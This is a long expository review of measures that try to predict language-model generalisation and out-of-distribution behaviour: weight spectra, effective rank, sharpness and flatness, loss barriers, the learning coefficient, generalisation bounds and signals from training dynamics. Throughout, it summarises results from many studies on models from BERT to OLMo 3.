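Hidden states depend on the texts a researcher chooses. An older line of work avoids this by using only the weights. Martin and Mahoney proposed that as training captures correlations in the data, it leaves a recognisable pattern in a network's weight matrices. For a weight matrix W, the relevant numbers are the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are large for the directions that W amplifies most. In well-trained networks, a few eigenvalues are often far larger than the rest, and the upper part of their distribution roughly follows a power law:

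p(λ) ∝ λ^(−α)

The exponent α describes how quickly eigenvalues become rare as their size λ increases. Making λ ten times as large reduces the density of eigenvalues by a factor of 100 if α is 2, and by a factor of 10,000 if α is 4. A smaller α therefore means a heavier tail, and the theory predicts that models with a smaller α are better. Researchers average α over the layers to get one number for the whole model.

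In *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022), Yang, Theisen and colleagues, including Martin and Mahoney, tested this and 27 other measures on transformers. They trained 360 models to translate German into English, varying the amount of data, learning rate, width and depth, and scored them with BLEU, which compares a translation with a human one.

Measures of the spectrum's shape, including α and variants that fit other curves, generally tracked translation quality better than measures of the weights' overall size. The size measures tracked the generalisation gap, which is the training score minus the test score. This gap doesn't help much in choosing a model, because a model that does equally badly on training and test data has no gap.

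Even the shape measures were reliable only under some conditions. Among models with well-chosen settings, those with heavier tails translated better. Adding models trained with very high learning rates could reverse this trend overall, although it still held within groups of similar models. A forecaster would therefore need to know that a model was well trained before using α to judge its quality.

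Yang and colleagues also examined 51 pretrained models from families such as BERT, GPT-2 and T5. They assumed that larger models in a family were better instead of measuring their quality. The shape measures again did better than most size measures, but none had a particularly strong rank correlation with model size. Model size is also already known, so predicting it is a weak test. In a set of 24 small BERTs, one shape measure correctly ranked wider models as better but wrongly did the same for shallower ones. The translation tests used ordinary test data, so they don't show whether α predicts behaviour on OOD inputs either.

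### Later tests on 108 models

A more controlled study gives reason to doubt a related measure, effective rank, which uses the same formula as effective dimension but with a matrix's singular values in place of the eigenvalues. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) pretrained 108 small models with 4 to 75 million weights, not counting the token vectors. They varied the amount of data, batch size, weight decay and learning rate, then measured the effective rank of each model's final hidden states and of the output matrix that turns those states into scores for tokens.

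Larger models and models trained on more data have a lower loss on ordinary text, so Kulkarni and colleagues accounted for size and the amount of data when correlating both measures with that loss. The rank correlation shrank from −0.70 to −0.21 for the output matrix and from 0.77 to −0.01 for the hidden states.

The effective rank of the output matrix is a poor guide to loss because training settings affect the two differently. Larger batches raised the effective rank, but beyond a certain size they made the loss worse. Stronger weight decay also raised the rank, although the smallest models did best with little weight decay. Some models of the same size had almost the same loss but very different effective ranks.

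Earlier work blamed low effective rank for the worsening loss of small Pythia models late in pretraining. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter model with nearly the same design and settings as the smallest of these, and its rank did not fall and its loss did not worsen. Another version, trained with less data and smaller batches, had a low rank but no worsening loss, so a low rank is not enough to cause the problem.

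Kulkarni and colleagues used text in many programming languages as OOD data. Loss on this text was almost linear in ordinary loss, so ordinary loss was the better predictor. It is less helpful for comparing models with the same ordinary loss, and loss on code does not show which rule a model follows. After fine-tuning on Python code, neither effective rank nor pretraining loss reliably predicted performance. The researchers recommend comparing such measures only between models trained with matching settings, and not using them to select models. Their models were tiny, and batch size affected the rank less in the larger ones, so the results may differ at scale.

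### When more learned structure is less useful

Similar scores can rank training datasets instead of models. Epiplexity, a recent proposal, aims to measure how much structure a learner with limited computation can extract from a dataset, as opposed to random detail it cannot predict. Researchers have to estimate it from training runs, so the result depends on those runs, much as description length depends on the probe. Such a score can explain why one dataset leads to better generalisation than another only if the structure it measures is relevant to the task.

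*A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Hongmin Li, 2026) constructs two artificial datasets for which this fails. Each sequence has 64 tokens. The first 58 are background, built from nested and repeated patterns. The last six contain an answer and two tokens from a special vocabulary, which is divided into two hidden groups. The answer indicates whether the two tokens belong to the same group in informative sequences, and is random in the others.

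Dataset A has a highly regular background, but only 10% of its sequences are informative, compared with 95% in dataset B, whose background is much less regular. Li trained a separate four-layer transformer on each dataset. The score for total learned structure was essentially the negative of the lowest validation loss, so predictable text scored high. Li then froze each model and trained a small neural network to predict the answer from the hidden state just before it. The OOD test changed the background's tokens and repetitions but kept the rule for the answer.

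| Random seed | Score: A minus B | OOD accuracy: B minus A |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1.24 | −0.6 points |
| 123 | 1.24 | 24.9 points |
| 456 | 1.22 | 47.4 points |

A scored higher than B in all three runs, but B led to higher OOD accuracy in two of them. When both datasets had the same share of informative sequences, A still scored higher, and the average difference in OOD accuracy shrank to 0.6 points. The score therefore depended mainly on the background. When both had the same background instead, A no longer scored higher, but B's average advantage in OOD accuracy was only 1.6 points. The large differences in the main experiment therefore seem to require datasets that differ in both background and share of informative sequences.

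Random answers in most of A's sequences could also have lowered A's accuracy. Li repeated the comparison, training and testing the small network only on informative sequences, and B scored higher in all three runs, by 1.5, 26.9 and 48.4 points. But this left about 5,000 training examples for A's network and 47,500 for B's, so some of the difference may reflect the amount of training data rather than what the hidden states contained.

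Li claims only that a score of this kind can rank two datasets in the opposite order to OOD accuracy, even when the model design and test procedure are the same. The experiment does not measure epiplexity as formally defined. Its datasets were built to separate background from relevant structure, so they cannot show how often the score and OOD accuracy diverge in real text. Li notes that the scores may correlate with OOD accuracy when a dataset's most common patterns are the ones the task requires.

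## The shape of the loss surface

Effective dimension and weight spectra summarise a model's hidden states and weights as they are. Other measures depend on how the loss changes when the weights change. Researchers picture the loss as a surface. For a network with only two weights, each position on the surface would be one setting of the weights, and the height there would be the loss. A language model's loss surface has a dimension for every weight, but training still moves the weights downhill towards a minimum.

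### Flat and sharp minima

A minimum is flat if the loss stays low in a wide region around it, and sharp if the loss rises quickly. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that networks at flat minima should generalise better. One reason is that new data have a slightly different loss surface from the training data. If the training loss at a distance w from the minimum is ½kw², and the surface for new data has the same shape but is shifted sideways by 0.1, then at the training minimum the loss on new data is 0.005 above its lowest value when the curvature k is 1, and 0.5 above it when k is 100. Another reason is that a network at a flat minimum has a shorter description length, because its weights can be rounded to fewer bits with little increase in loss.

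A common definition of sharpness is the largest rise in loss that a small change to the weights can cause:

sharpness = max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all changes δ of length at most ρ

Here w is the list of all weights, L is the loss and ρ is the maximum size of the change to the weights. At a minimum of the loss, sharpness is about ½ρ²λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. This eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. Some researchers instead use the Hessian's trace, which is the sum of the curvatures along a full set of mutually perpendicular directions.

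### The same function with a different sharpness

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, pointed out that these numbers can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. For example, suppose a network with two positive weights, a and b, computes b × max(0, ax). Doubling a and halving b leaves every output unchanged. If the only training example is x = 1 with the correct output 1, and the loss is ½(ab − 1)², then every pair with ab = 1 is a minimum, where λ_max is a² + b².

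| a | b | Output for x = 1 | λ_max | Loss after adding 0.1 to b | Loss after raising both weights by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 100.01 | 0.5 | 0.022 |

The second network is about 50 times as sharp as the first, although they give the same output for every input. Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling can make the minima of such networks arbitrarily sharp. Transformers allow similar rescaling. For example, attention depends on the product of two weight matrices, so multiplying one matrix by ten and dividing the other by ten leaves attention unchanged.

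Adaptive sharpness removes this problem by letting each weight change only in proportion to its size, as in the last column of the table. But it still depends on the scale of the output. Once a classifier gets all its training examples right, multiplying its output scores by a large number lowers both its loss and its sharpness without changing any answer. *Rényi Sharpness*, a 2025 paper proposing another measure that rescaling does not affect, notes that such measures still differ in how well they track generalisation.

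### Large tests on image classifiers

Sharpness predicted generalisation well in the first large comparison of such measures, which used image classifiers. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 networks and tested over 40 measures. Their main analysis covered 2,187 combinations of seven training settings, such as depth, width and learning rate. They stopped each run at about the same training loss, so that a measure could not predict generalisation just by tracking that loss.

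They then checked whether each measure ranked the networks by generalisation gap. Their score was Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs ranked correctly − pairs ranked wrongly) / all pairs

A measure can get a good overall score by tracking a single setting. One that knew only a network's depth would score 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differed in just one setting:

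| Measure | All networks | Only learning rate differs | Only depth differs | Only width differs | Only dropout differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, adjusted for the size of the weights | 0.484 | 0.762 | 0.824 | 0.269 | 0.148 |
| Sharpness bound without this adjustment | 0.400 | 0.716 | 0.816 | 0.185 | −0.359 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.049 | 0.934 | 0.178 | 0.270 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.665 | −0.908 | −0.240 | −0.762 |

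Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The path norm combines the weights along every route from input to output, and the spectral bound multiplies together the largest singular value of each layer. In theory, networks with a higher spectral bound may generalise worse, but in practice they generalised better. The best measure, adjusted sharpness, ranked about 74% of pairs correctly.

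Averages like these can hide failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) compared pairs of training set-ups that differed in one setting, with ten random seeds for each set-up, and looked at the worst result for each of 24 measures. Every measure ranked at least one pair in the wrong order with all the seeds. Judging measures by their worst result is strict, and some were reliable for most pairs. Most measures predicted the effect of changing the amount of training data well, but none reliably predicted the effect of changing depth or width.

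The two studies' results also differed on depth. On one of the image datasets, Jiang and colleagues found measures that predicted the effect of depth well, while Dziugaite and colleagues found none that did much better than guessing on average. This may be partly because most of the networks in the first study used dropout and those in the second did not.

More recent work on images is also discouraging. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, changed only the training algorithm or learning rate of an image classifier. With small training sets, its path norm went from about 100,000 to about 0.1 and back, while its test error hardly changed. A sharpness-related bound varied less, but had nearly the same value for three datasets of very different difficulty.

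### Flatter transformers are not always better

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce et al., 2023) tested adaptive sharpness mostly on transformers, including BERTs fine-tuned on MNLI. Overall, sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation. It correlated better with training settings such as the learning rate, which helped generalisation in some experiments and harmed it in others. In several cases, sharper models had lower error on out-of-distribution data. Among 56 image transformers trained from scratch, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that methods meant to prevent overfitting can improve generalisation while making minima sharper, mainly in image models but also on a small language dataset.

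A stronger test is to deliberately train a model towards a flatter minimum. Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97 or 113. Such models often show grokking, which means they solve new sums only long after memorising the training ones. Harwani used sharpness-aware minimisation, which lowers the highest loss near the current weights instead of the loss at those weights.

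None of the 180 runs that used the flattening method without weight decay learned to solve new sums, although they reached the flattest minima. With weight decay, 99% of 200 runs succeeded, at much sharper minima. In one configuration, sharpness (λ_max) averaged about 0.055 with weight decay alone and 0.0007 with the mildest version of the flattening method alone. Some of this difference may arise because models without weight decay can keep scaling up their outputs after memorising the answers. Even so, the experiment shows that flatness is not enough for generalisation.

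Seeking flatness through sharpness-aware minimisation did help when combined with weight decay: the models needed up to four times fewer passes through the data to generalise. Harwani suggests that weight decay favours the general solution, while sharpness-aware minimisation makes it easier to leave the memorised one. To show that flatness alone can't distinguish these solutions, Harwani constructed a simple network that memorises each example with its own neuron and another that computes the true rule. Their Hessians have exactly the same trace, but with enough training examples, the network that computes the rule has smaller weights overall.

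Researchers have only begun to use flatness in the later training of large language models. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) describes itself as the first work to apply sharpness-aware minimisation at that stage, in reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

### Language models with equal loss

Flatness has looked more useful for comparing language models with the same pretraining loss. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated artificial text whose true word probabilities they could calculate, so they knew the lowest possible loss and could train several models almost down to it. They then tested how well classifiers could use the models' hidden states for other tasks, such as identifying parts of a sentence's grammatical structure.

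In one comparison, two transformers with 235 million weights both reached a loss of 3.20. One had ordinary training, while the other had an extra objective designed to make it worse at later tasks without raising its loss. The ordinary model had a Hessian trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, compared with 19.3 and 50.2% for the other. A lower trace also went with higher accuracy among models of different sizes with almost the same loss. As size increased, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

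These models gave almost the same word probabilities, so larger output scores can't explain why some had flatter loss surfaces. But model size, training time and the extra objective could each have affected flatness and accuracy separately.

Liu and colleagues offer a reason why ordinary training finds flatter minima. The next word is uncertain, so even a language model with the lowest possible loss gets slightly different corrections from each batch. They prove, under certain assumptions, that this noise makes the weights drift along the set of minima towards flatter ones, which have a lower trace. As predicted, the trace kept falling after the loss levelled off, and accuracy on the later tasks rose by 1.6 points on one dataset and 4.0 on another.

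They also proved that for a one-layer transformer trained on a simple bracket language, the flattest solution counts brackets, while other solutions with the same loss rely on random features. Counting is the correct rule in that language, because a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The proof gives no reason to expect flatness to favour the nesting rule in the 270 parentheses models. The experiments did not test on out-of-distribution data, and real language models do not reach the lowest possible loss.

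### Barriers between fine-tuned models

Two models can be equally flat and still lie in different parts of the loss surface. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, used this to study the 100 BERTs fine-tuned on MNLI. They mixed the weights of two models, θ_A and θ_B, in different proportions:

θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1

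Each mixture is a model, so its loss can be measured on ordinary MNLI examples. The barrier is the largest amount by which a mixture's loss exceeds the average of the two original models' losses, weighted in the same proportions as the mixture. For example, if the two models have losses of 0.40 and 0.44, their equally weighted average is 0.42. If the half-and-half mixture has a loss of 0.60, the barrier is at least 0.18.

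Comparing the loss only with its values at the ends of the line can miss a rise between two dips. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.40, 0.30, 0.38, 0.30 and 0.40. No point is higher than the ends, so the barrier is zero, even though the loss rises by 0.08 in the middle. Juneja and colleagues therefore used the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any part of the line. They calculated it for every pair of models and grouped models with small gaps between them.

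| | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 88 | 12 |
| Average accuracy on MNLI | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Average accuracy on HANS pairs with misleading lexical overlap | 30.1% | 9.6% |

None of the 12 models in the smaller cluster scored above about 16% on those HANS pairs. Sharpness predicted the HANS scores much less well than cluster membership did. But models in the larger cluster tended to do worse than those in the smaller one on HANS pairs where it is wrong to assume that a sentence implies any complete phrase within it. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models in the larger cluster use a shortcut based on sentence structure, while those in the smaller one mostly ignore word order.

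The clusters also differed slightly but consistently in accuracy on MNLI, so ordinary accuracy could partly predict which cluster a model belonged to. For models trained to recognise paraphrases, ordinary test scores separated the two clusters even more clearly than out-of-distribution scores did. The simple distance between two models' weights also predicted the clusters well, so the barriers may not be the most important factor.

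Juneja and colleagues found the clusters without using HANS, and got similar results when they measured the loss on training data alone. One could forecast a new BERT's behaviour by measuring the loss barriers between it and BERTs with known HANS scores. This might even work before training ends, because paraphrase models near the centre of a cluster moved further into it as training continued. But the published results don't include a test on held-out models.

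The pattern was also absent in RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but longer pretraining. Fine-tuned RoBERTas had barriers of similar size but no clear clusters, and they did better on HANS. Training BERT's new classifier before the rest of the model also largely removed the clusters.

### The local learning coefficient

Sharpness measures how steeply the loss rises. The local learning coefficient, λ, instead measures how quickly the set of good weight settings shrinks as the standard becomes stricter. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, leaving out a possible logarithmic factor:

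V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

The constant c does not affect λ. Three simple loss functions of two weights, u and v, show how this works:

| Loss near the minimum | λ | Reduction in V when ε becomes 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 1 | 100 times |
| u² | 1/2 | 10 times |
| u⁴ | 1/4 | About 3 times |

In the second case, v has no effect on the loss, so many more settings remain good. A surface with such directions is called degenerate, and a lower λ means more degeneracy. Unlike sharpness, λ doesn't change under rescaling. In the network that computes b × max(0, ax), λ is 1/2 at both a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1.

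Researchers can't calculate volumes in millions of dimensions, so they estimate λ by sampling. They add noise to the training algorithm, keep the weights near their trained values and record the average loss. With n training examples, the estimate is:

λ ≈ (n / ln n) × (average loss nearby − loss at the trained weights)

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland and colleagues tracked this estimate while training small transformers on text and on regression problems given in the prompt. They used changes in degeneracy to help divide training into stages, and these stages matched changes in the models' structure and behaviour. They call this preliminary evidence of a link. The evidence concerns changes during a model's training, so it does not show that λ can predict which rule a finished model will follow. Two models could also have the same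 λ and follow different rules, since λ measures only how many ways there are to reach a low loss.

### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee that a model's error on new data will probably not exceed a certain value. One standard kind uses the number of bits K needed to describe the trained model:

error on new data ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/p)) / 2n)

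Here n is the number of training examples and p is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 50,000 examples and p = 0.05, the bound is 0.26 above the training error for a model that takes 10,000 bits to describe. For a model that takes a million bits, it is 2.63 above, which makes the guarantee worthless because no error rate exceeds 1. Lotfi and colleagues therefore compressed networks heavily before computing bounds, first for image classifiers and later for language models.

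A tight bound does not necessarily explain why a model generalises. Zhang and Louis examined Lotfi and colleagues' bounds for image classifiers and found that most of the bounds' value came from the compressed network's errors on its training data. The complexity term hardly changed with the dataset or the number of examples.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), by Finzi and colleagues, gives a bound for language models whose size and amount of training data make the best use of a fixed amount of computation. It depends on three quantities:

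- the number of weights per training token, which stays roughly constant as such models grow
- how much the loss varies from token to token, which falls with size
- how much worse the model gets when its weights are stored less precisely, which also falls with size

The guaranteed maximum gap between the loss on the training text and on new text therefore shrinks as models grow. But these bounds assume that the new text comes from the same source as the training text. A bound on ordinary MNLI error doesn't limit errors on HANS, so it can hold for all 100 BERTs however differently they behave on HANS.

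Zhang and Louis had more success with a bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data, which resembles the evidence used to compare probes. The bound correctly ranked three image datasets by difficulty. By design, it depends only on the network's architecture and data, not the training algorithm, so it can't distinguish models that differ only in their random seed.

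## What the course of training reveals

Two models can reach the same final loss after learning in different ways. To compare how they learned, researchers record the loss during training and regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Some signals in these records appear early enough to predict a run's outcome, while others appear after the run ends and can only help explain it.

### Accuracy before memorisation

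Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on mathematics problems with written solutions. Several runs ended with almost perfect accuracy on the training problems but very different accuracy on test problems. By then the models could recite the written solutions, so their training accuracy was weak evidence that they could solve the problems. A correct answer is better evidence when the model reaches it by its own steps.

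Kang and colleagues therefore use the accuracy a model had on each training problem before it memorised the solution. They measure memorisation by perplexity, which is 1 if the model is certain to reproduce the solution's n tokens and higher otherwise:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) log P(written solution))

A problem counts as memorised once its perplexity falls to a threshold p. If Acc_k is the share of sampled answers that are right after k passes through the data, the accuracy before memorisation after m passes is:

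A_m = min{ max over k ≤ m of (Acc_k if perplexity_k > p, otherwise 0), Acc_m }

The minimum lowers the score if the model has since got worse at the problem. This invented example has two problems and a threshold of 1.5:

| Pass | Problem 1: accuracy | Problem 1: perplexity | Problem 2: accuracy | Problem 2: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2.4 | 0% | 2.6 |
| 2 | 70% | 1.9 | 10% | 2.1 |
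| 3 | 100% | 1.1 | 100% | 1.1 |

Training accuracy ends at 100% for both problems, but accuracy before memorisation is 70% for the first and 10% for the second. The predicted test accuracy is the average of these last two figures, 40%.

The predictions matched test accuracy with an R² of 0.94 on GSM8K and 0.95 on MATH for Llama, and 0.97 and 0.88 for Gemma. The threshold must be chosen for each model and dataset using test results from one to three runs. The chosen threshold then worked on held-out runs and held-out test problems. The high R² is partly due to the choice of runs, whose learning rates differed by a factor of up to 1,000, and to the use of several checkpoints from each run. The test problems were also in-distribution. The measure estimates a checkpoint's current accuracy, so it can replace a test but does not predict the effect of further training.

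A model's accuracy before memorisation shows which individual problems it has learned only to recite. When Kang and colleagues made the model begin its solution with a phrase that did not match the written solution, such as "We know that", accuracy fell most on problems with low accuracy before memorisation. They then had GPT rephrase problems that scored below 75%, added these to the training data and repeated the process for five rounds. This reached the same test accuracy as adding randomly chosen problems, with about half as much data on GSM8K and about two-thirds as much on the easier levels of MATH.

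Earlier training runs can also help predict which problems a model will get better at in a new run. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared the gains from new reinforcement learning runs with those of an existing checkpoint trained from the same base model. For two base models, the checkpoint's gains correlated with the new gains more strongly than a larger model's success rate did. The larger model's correlations were 0.38 and 0.22, and the checkpoint's were higher by 0.13 and 0.12. This forecast can be made before the new run, but only if someone has already post-trained the same base model.

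### Training speed

Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, connects the speed of learning with Bayesian evidence, which Immer and colleagues used to compare probes. Like description length, it depends on how well a model predicts each example before learning from it, so losses sampled during training are enough to estimate it. In its simplest form, the score is:

score = Σᵢ (loss on example i just before training on it)

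Of two models that start and end with the same loss, the one that learned faster gets the lower score and should generalise better.

The reason is that a model learns quickly when an update on one example also helps with others. If gᵢ and gⱼ are the gradients of the loss on examples i and j, and η is the learning rate, a small update on example i changes the loss on example j by approximately:

change in loss on j ≈ −η (gᵢ · gⱼ)

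When the gradients for two examples point in similar directions, the update lowers the loss on both. A model that memorises each example separately gets little of this benefit, so its loss on new examples falls slowly.

Lyle derived estimators of the evidence, along with analogous scores for neural networks, and used the scores to rank network designs. These scores need no test set, but they reflect how quickly a model learns the kind of data it trains on and don't measure how it behaves on out-of-distribution data.

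### Inside delayed generalisation

In grokking, the training loss gives no sign of when a model will start to generalise. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) looked for signs inside a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon fitted these pairs, but needed about 10,000 passes through them before it could solve the others.

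Nanda and colleagues worked out the method that the finished network uses. It represents a number a as the angle 2πka/113 on a circle, where k is a whole number. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and a full turn removes 113 from the sum. For 100 + 20, the angle is the same as for the right answer, 7. The network scores every possible answer c by adding up terms of the form:

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

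This is 1 when c is right, but with k = 1 a neighbouring answer would score 0.998. The network uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and their waves peak together only at the right answer.

Nanda and colleagues used this analysis to define two progress measures. Restricted loss is calculated using only the parts of the output that come from these five frequencies, so it falls as the general method develops. Excluded loss is calculated on the training pairs with those parts removed, so it rises as the network comes to rely on the general method.

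| Phase | Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Begins to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Falls suddenly |

So the network built the general method gradually, while its test loss stayed high. The loss then fell suddenly when weight decay removed the memorised solution. Weight decay also seems to remove leftover circuits in the parentheses models.

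These measures could not have forecast the improvement, because Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to find the five frequencies. They also could not tell how far the measures must move before test loss falls. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers typically derive progress measures from a finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

It is easier to predict which settings lead to grokking. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) extrapolated from measurements of how quickly models memorise and generalise, and correctly predicted that the range of model sizes that consistently grok would narrow as the prime number in the task grew. In the simplified model in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), the starting weights, the strength of the signal, regularisation and the amount of data together determine whether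 and when grokking occurs.

### Maps of training runs

A more general approach is to look for stages of training without first working out how the network solves the task. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, computed 14 statistics from the weights at each checkpoint, including the average size of the weights in each layer and the mean and variance of the weights and biases and of the weight matrices' singular values. They rescaled each statistic to mean zero and standard deviation one.

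They then fitted a hidden Markov model to the sequences from many runs. It assumes that a run is always in one of a few latent states, which are unrelated to a language model's hidden states. Each latent state depends only on the previous one and tends to produce certain statistics. For latent states sₜ and statistics zₜ, the probability of a run is:

P(s, z) = Πₜ P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) × N(zₜ; mean and covariance of state sₜ)

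N is the normal distribution. An algorithm chooses the transition probabilities, means and covariances that make the recorded statistics most likely. Hu and colleagues chose the number of states using held-out runs and a criterion that penalises complexity. The result is a map of the states and the transitions between them.

To find out which states slow learning, a regression was used to predict each run's convergence time, the point at which accuracy crosses a threshold, from the share of checkpoints the run spent in each state. A detour state is one that some successful runs skip and that is associated with later convergence in this regression.

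In 40 runs of the addition task, the fastest route went directly from the first state to the one with low test loss. On this route, the overall size of the weights fell by 1.68 standard deviations. On slower routes, it fell by either 0.59 or 2.08 in the first transition, so both smaller and larger drops were associated with delay. Design choices that stabilise training, such as normalisation layers, greatly reduced the delay. Image networks had all followed one route, but they developed detours when Hu and colleagues removed such features.

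The regression uses states from the whole run, and Hu and colleagues say they are not forecasting convergence. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing a forecast. It used 50 pretraining runs of Pythia models, with ten seeds for each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million weights. Two of the largest models had sudden spikes in their loss and ended with poor accuracy. Unlike the stable runs, these two returned to earlier states in their maps.

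For the ten largest models, the number of checkpoints in each state predicted final accuracy with an R² of 0.99, but the regression was fitted and scored on the same ten runs, including two failed runs that were clear outliers. For the models with 160 million weights, where no run failed, R² was only 0.03. States learned from most of the smaller sizes also identified the two failed runs among the largest models. These runs left the usual path long before their accuracy fell, but a reliable prediction required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

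### Warnings before an ability appears

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested whether an internal signal can give useful advance warning that a model will develop induction, the ability to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token after it will follow again. For example, once "Li Bai" has appeared, the model can predict "Bai" the next time it reads "Li". Small transformers do this with two attention heads in successive layers. The earlier one, a previous-token head, attends from each token to the one before it.

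Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with the same settings and different seeds. Induction appeared after between 5,650 and 7,400 steps. Two signals ranked the runs equally well but differed in how much warning they gave:

| Signal | Rank correlation with the time induction appeared | Median warning |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head forms | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss falls below a threshold | 0.977 | 50 steps |

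The loss threshold, even though it was chosen with hindsight, detected little more than the change already under way. The previous-token head allowed a forecast that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps later. With this rule fixed in advance, the forecast was right for all ten runs of a wider model and nine of ten runs on a different artificial language.

To check for false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not learn induction, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The signal gave no false alarms in these models. In another language, where attending to the previous token was useful in itself, the signal gave false alarms for all ten models that could not learn induction. Requiring an early sign of copying as well eliminated these false alarms, and the median warning time in this language was 1,900 steps.

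The interval of about 975 steps changed with the training settings, and halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long. The signal's relative timing was more stable. Across 80 runs, it typically appeared 84% of the way to induction, and a forecast based on this proportion was right for all five runs at a new learning rate. The method still requires a known mechanism and has worked only for small models. It also predicts when an ability will appear, which is easier than predicting which of several rules a model will follow.

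The order in which models learn grammar is also predictable. In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) tracked models on BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. When two sizes of GPT-2 had equal overall performance, their accuracies across the sets had a correlation above 0.9. Training data and architecture had only a modest effect. Overall performance is therefore a good guide to which grammatical rules a typical model has learned so far, but a pattern shared by all models can't be used to predict how two of them will differ.

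### Signals in the pretraining of larger models

Grokking experiments repeat a small dataset thousands of times, whereas pretraining usually shows a model most texts only once. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for a similar delay in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, or experts, and uses only a few for each token. Accuracy on test questions often rose well after the loss on related training texts had levelled off. During this delay, different texts began to take more similar routes through the experts.

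The difference between routes correlated with test accuracy at −0.93 to −0.98 in four subject areas, while training loss tracked accuracy inconsistently. But this analysis used at most ten checkpoints from a single run, all from after accuracy had started to rise. As with the grid-world model, anything that changed steadily over that period would have correlated with accuracy.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, also object that Li, Fan and Zhou fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the delay may not come from pretraining alone. They tested models with 35 million to 130 million weights directly on BLiMP. They divided the sentence pairs by whether the phrase that determines which sentence is grammatical, such as "this sketch", appeared word for word in the training text. In five of six suitable sets, the model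 with 60 million weights reached 80% accuracy on familiar phrases 100 to 900 steps before it did on unfamiliar ones. Random divisions of the same size did not produce such delays. But familiar phrases may also contain more common words, which could in itself make them easier.

Larger models can also lose and regain generalisation during training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo 3 on prompts in which a superficial pattern leads to the wrong answer. In one test, the answers to a series of sums happen to be 1, 2 and 3, and the next question is 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4 instead of 8. The version with 32 billion weights scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable during pretraining.

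Wen and colleagues suggest that general and superficial circuits compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data may determine which ones dominate. Whatever the cause, these tests can help in choosing a checkpoint for later training. Wen and colleagues compared a checkpoint that did well on the tests, at 4.5 trillion tokens, with one that did badly, at 4.9 trillion. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the first scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and the second 29.8%. After general fine-tuning, the first was also better at resisting attacks that supply the opening words of a harmful answer (53% against 21%). The evidence comes mainly from these two checkpoints. Results on different datasets often correlated weakly, so a single test would be a poor basis for choosing a checkpoint.

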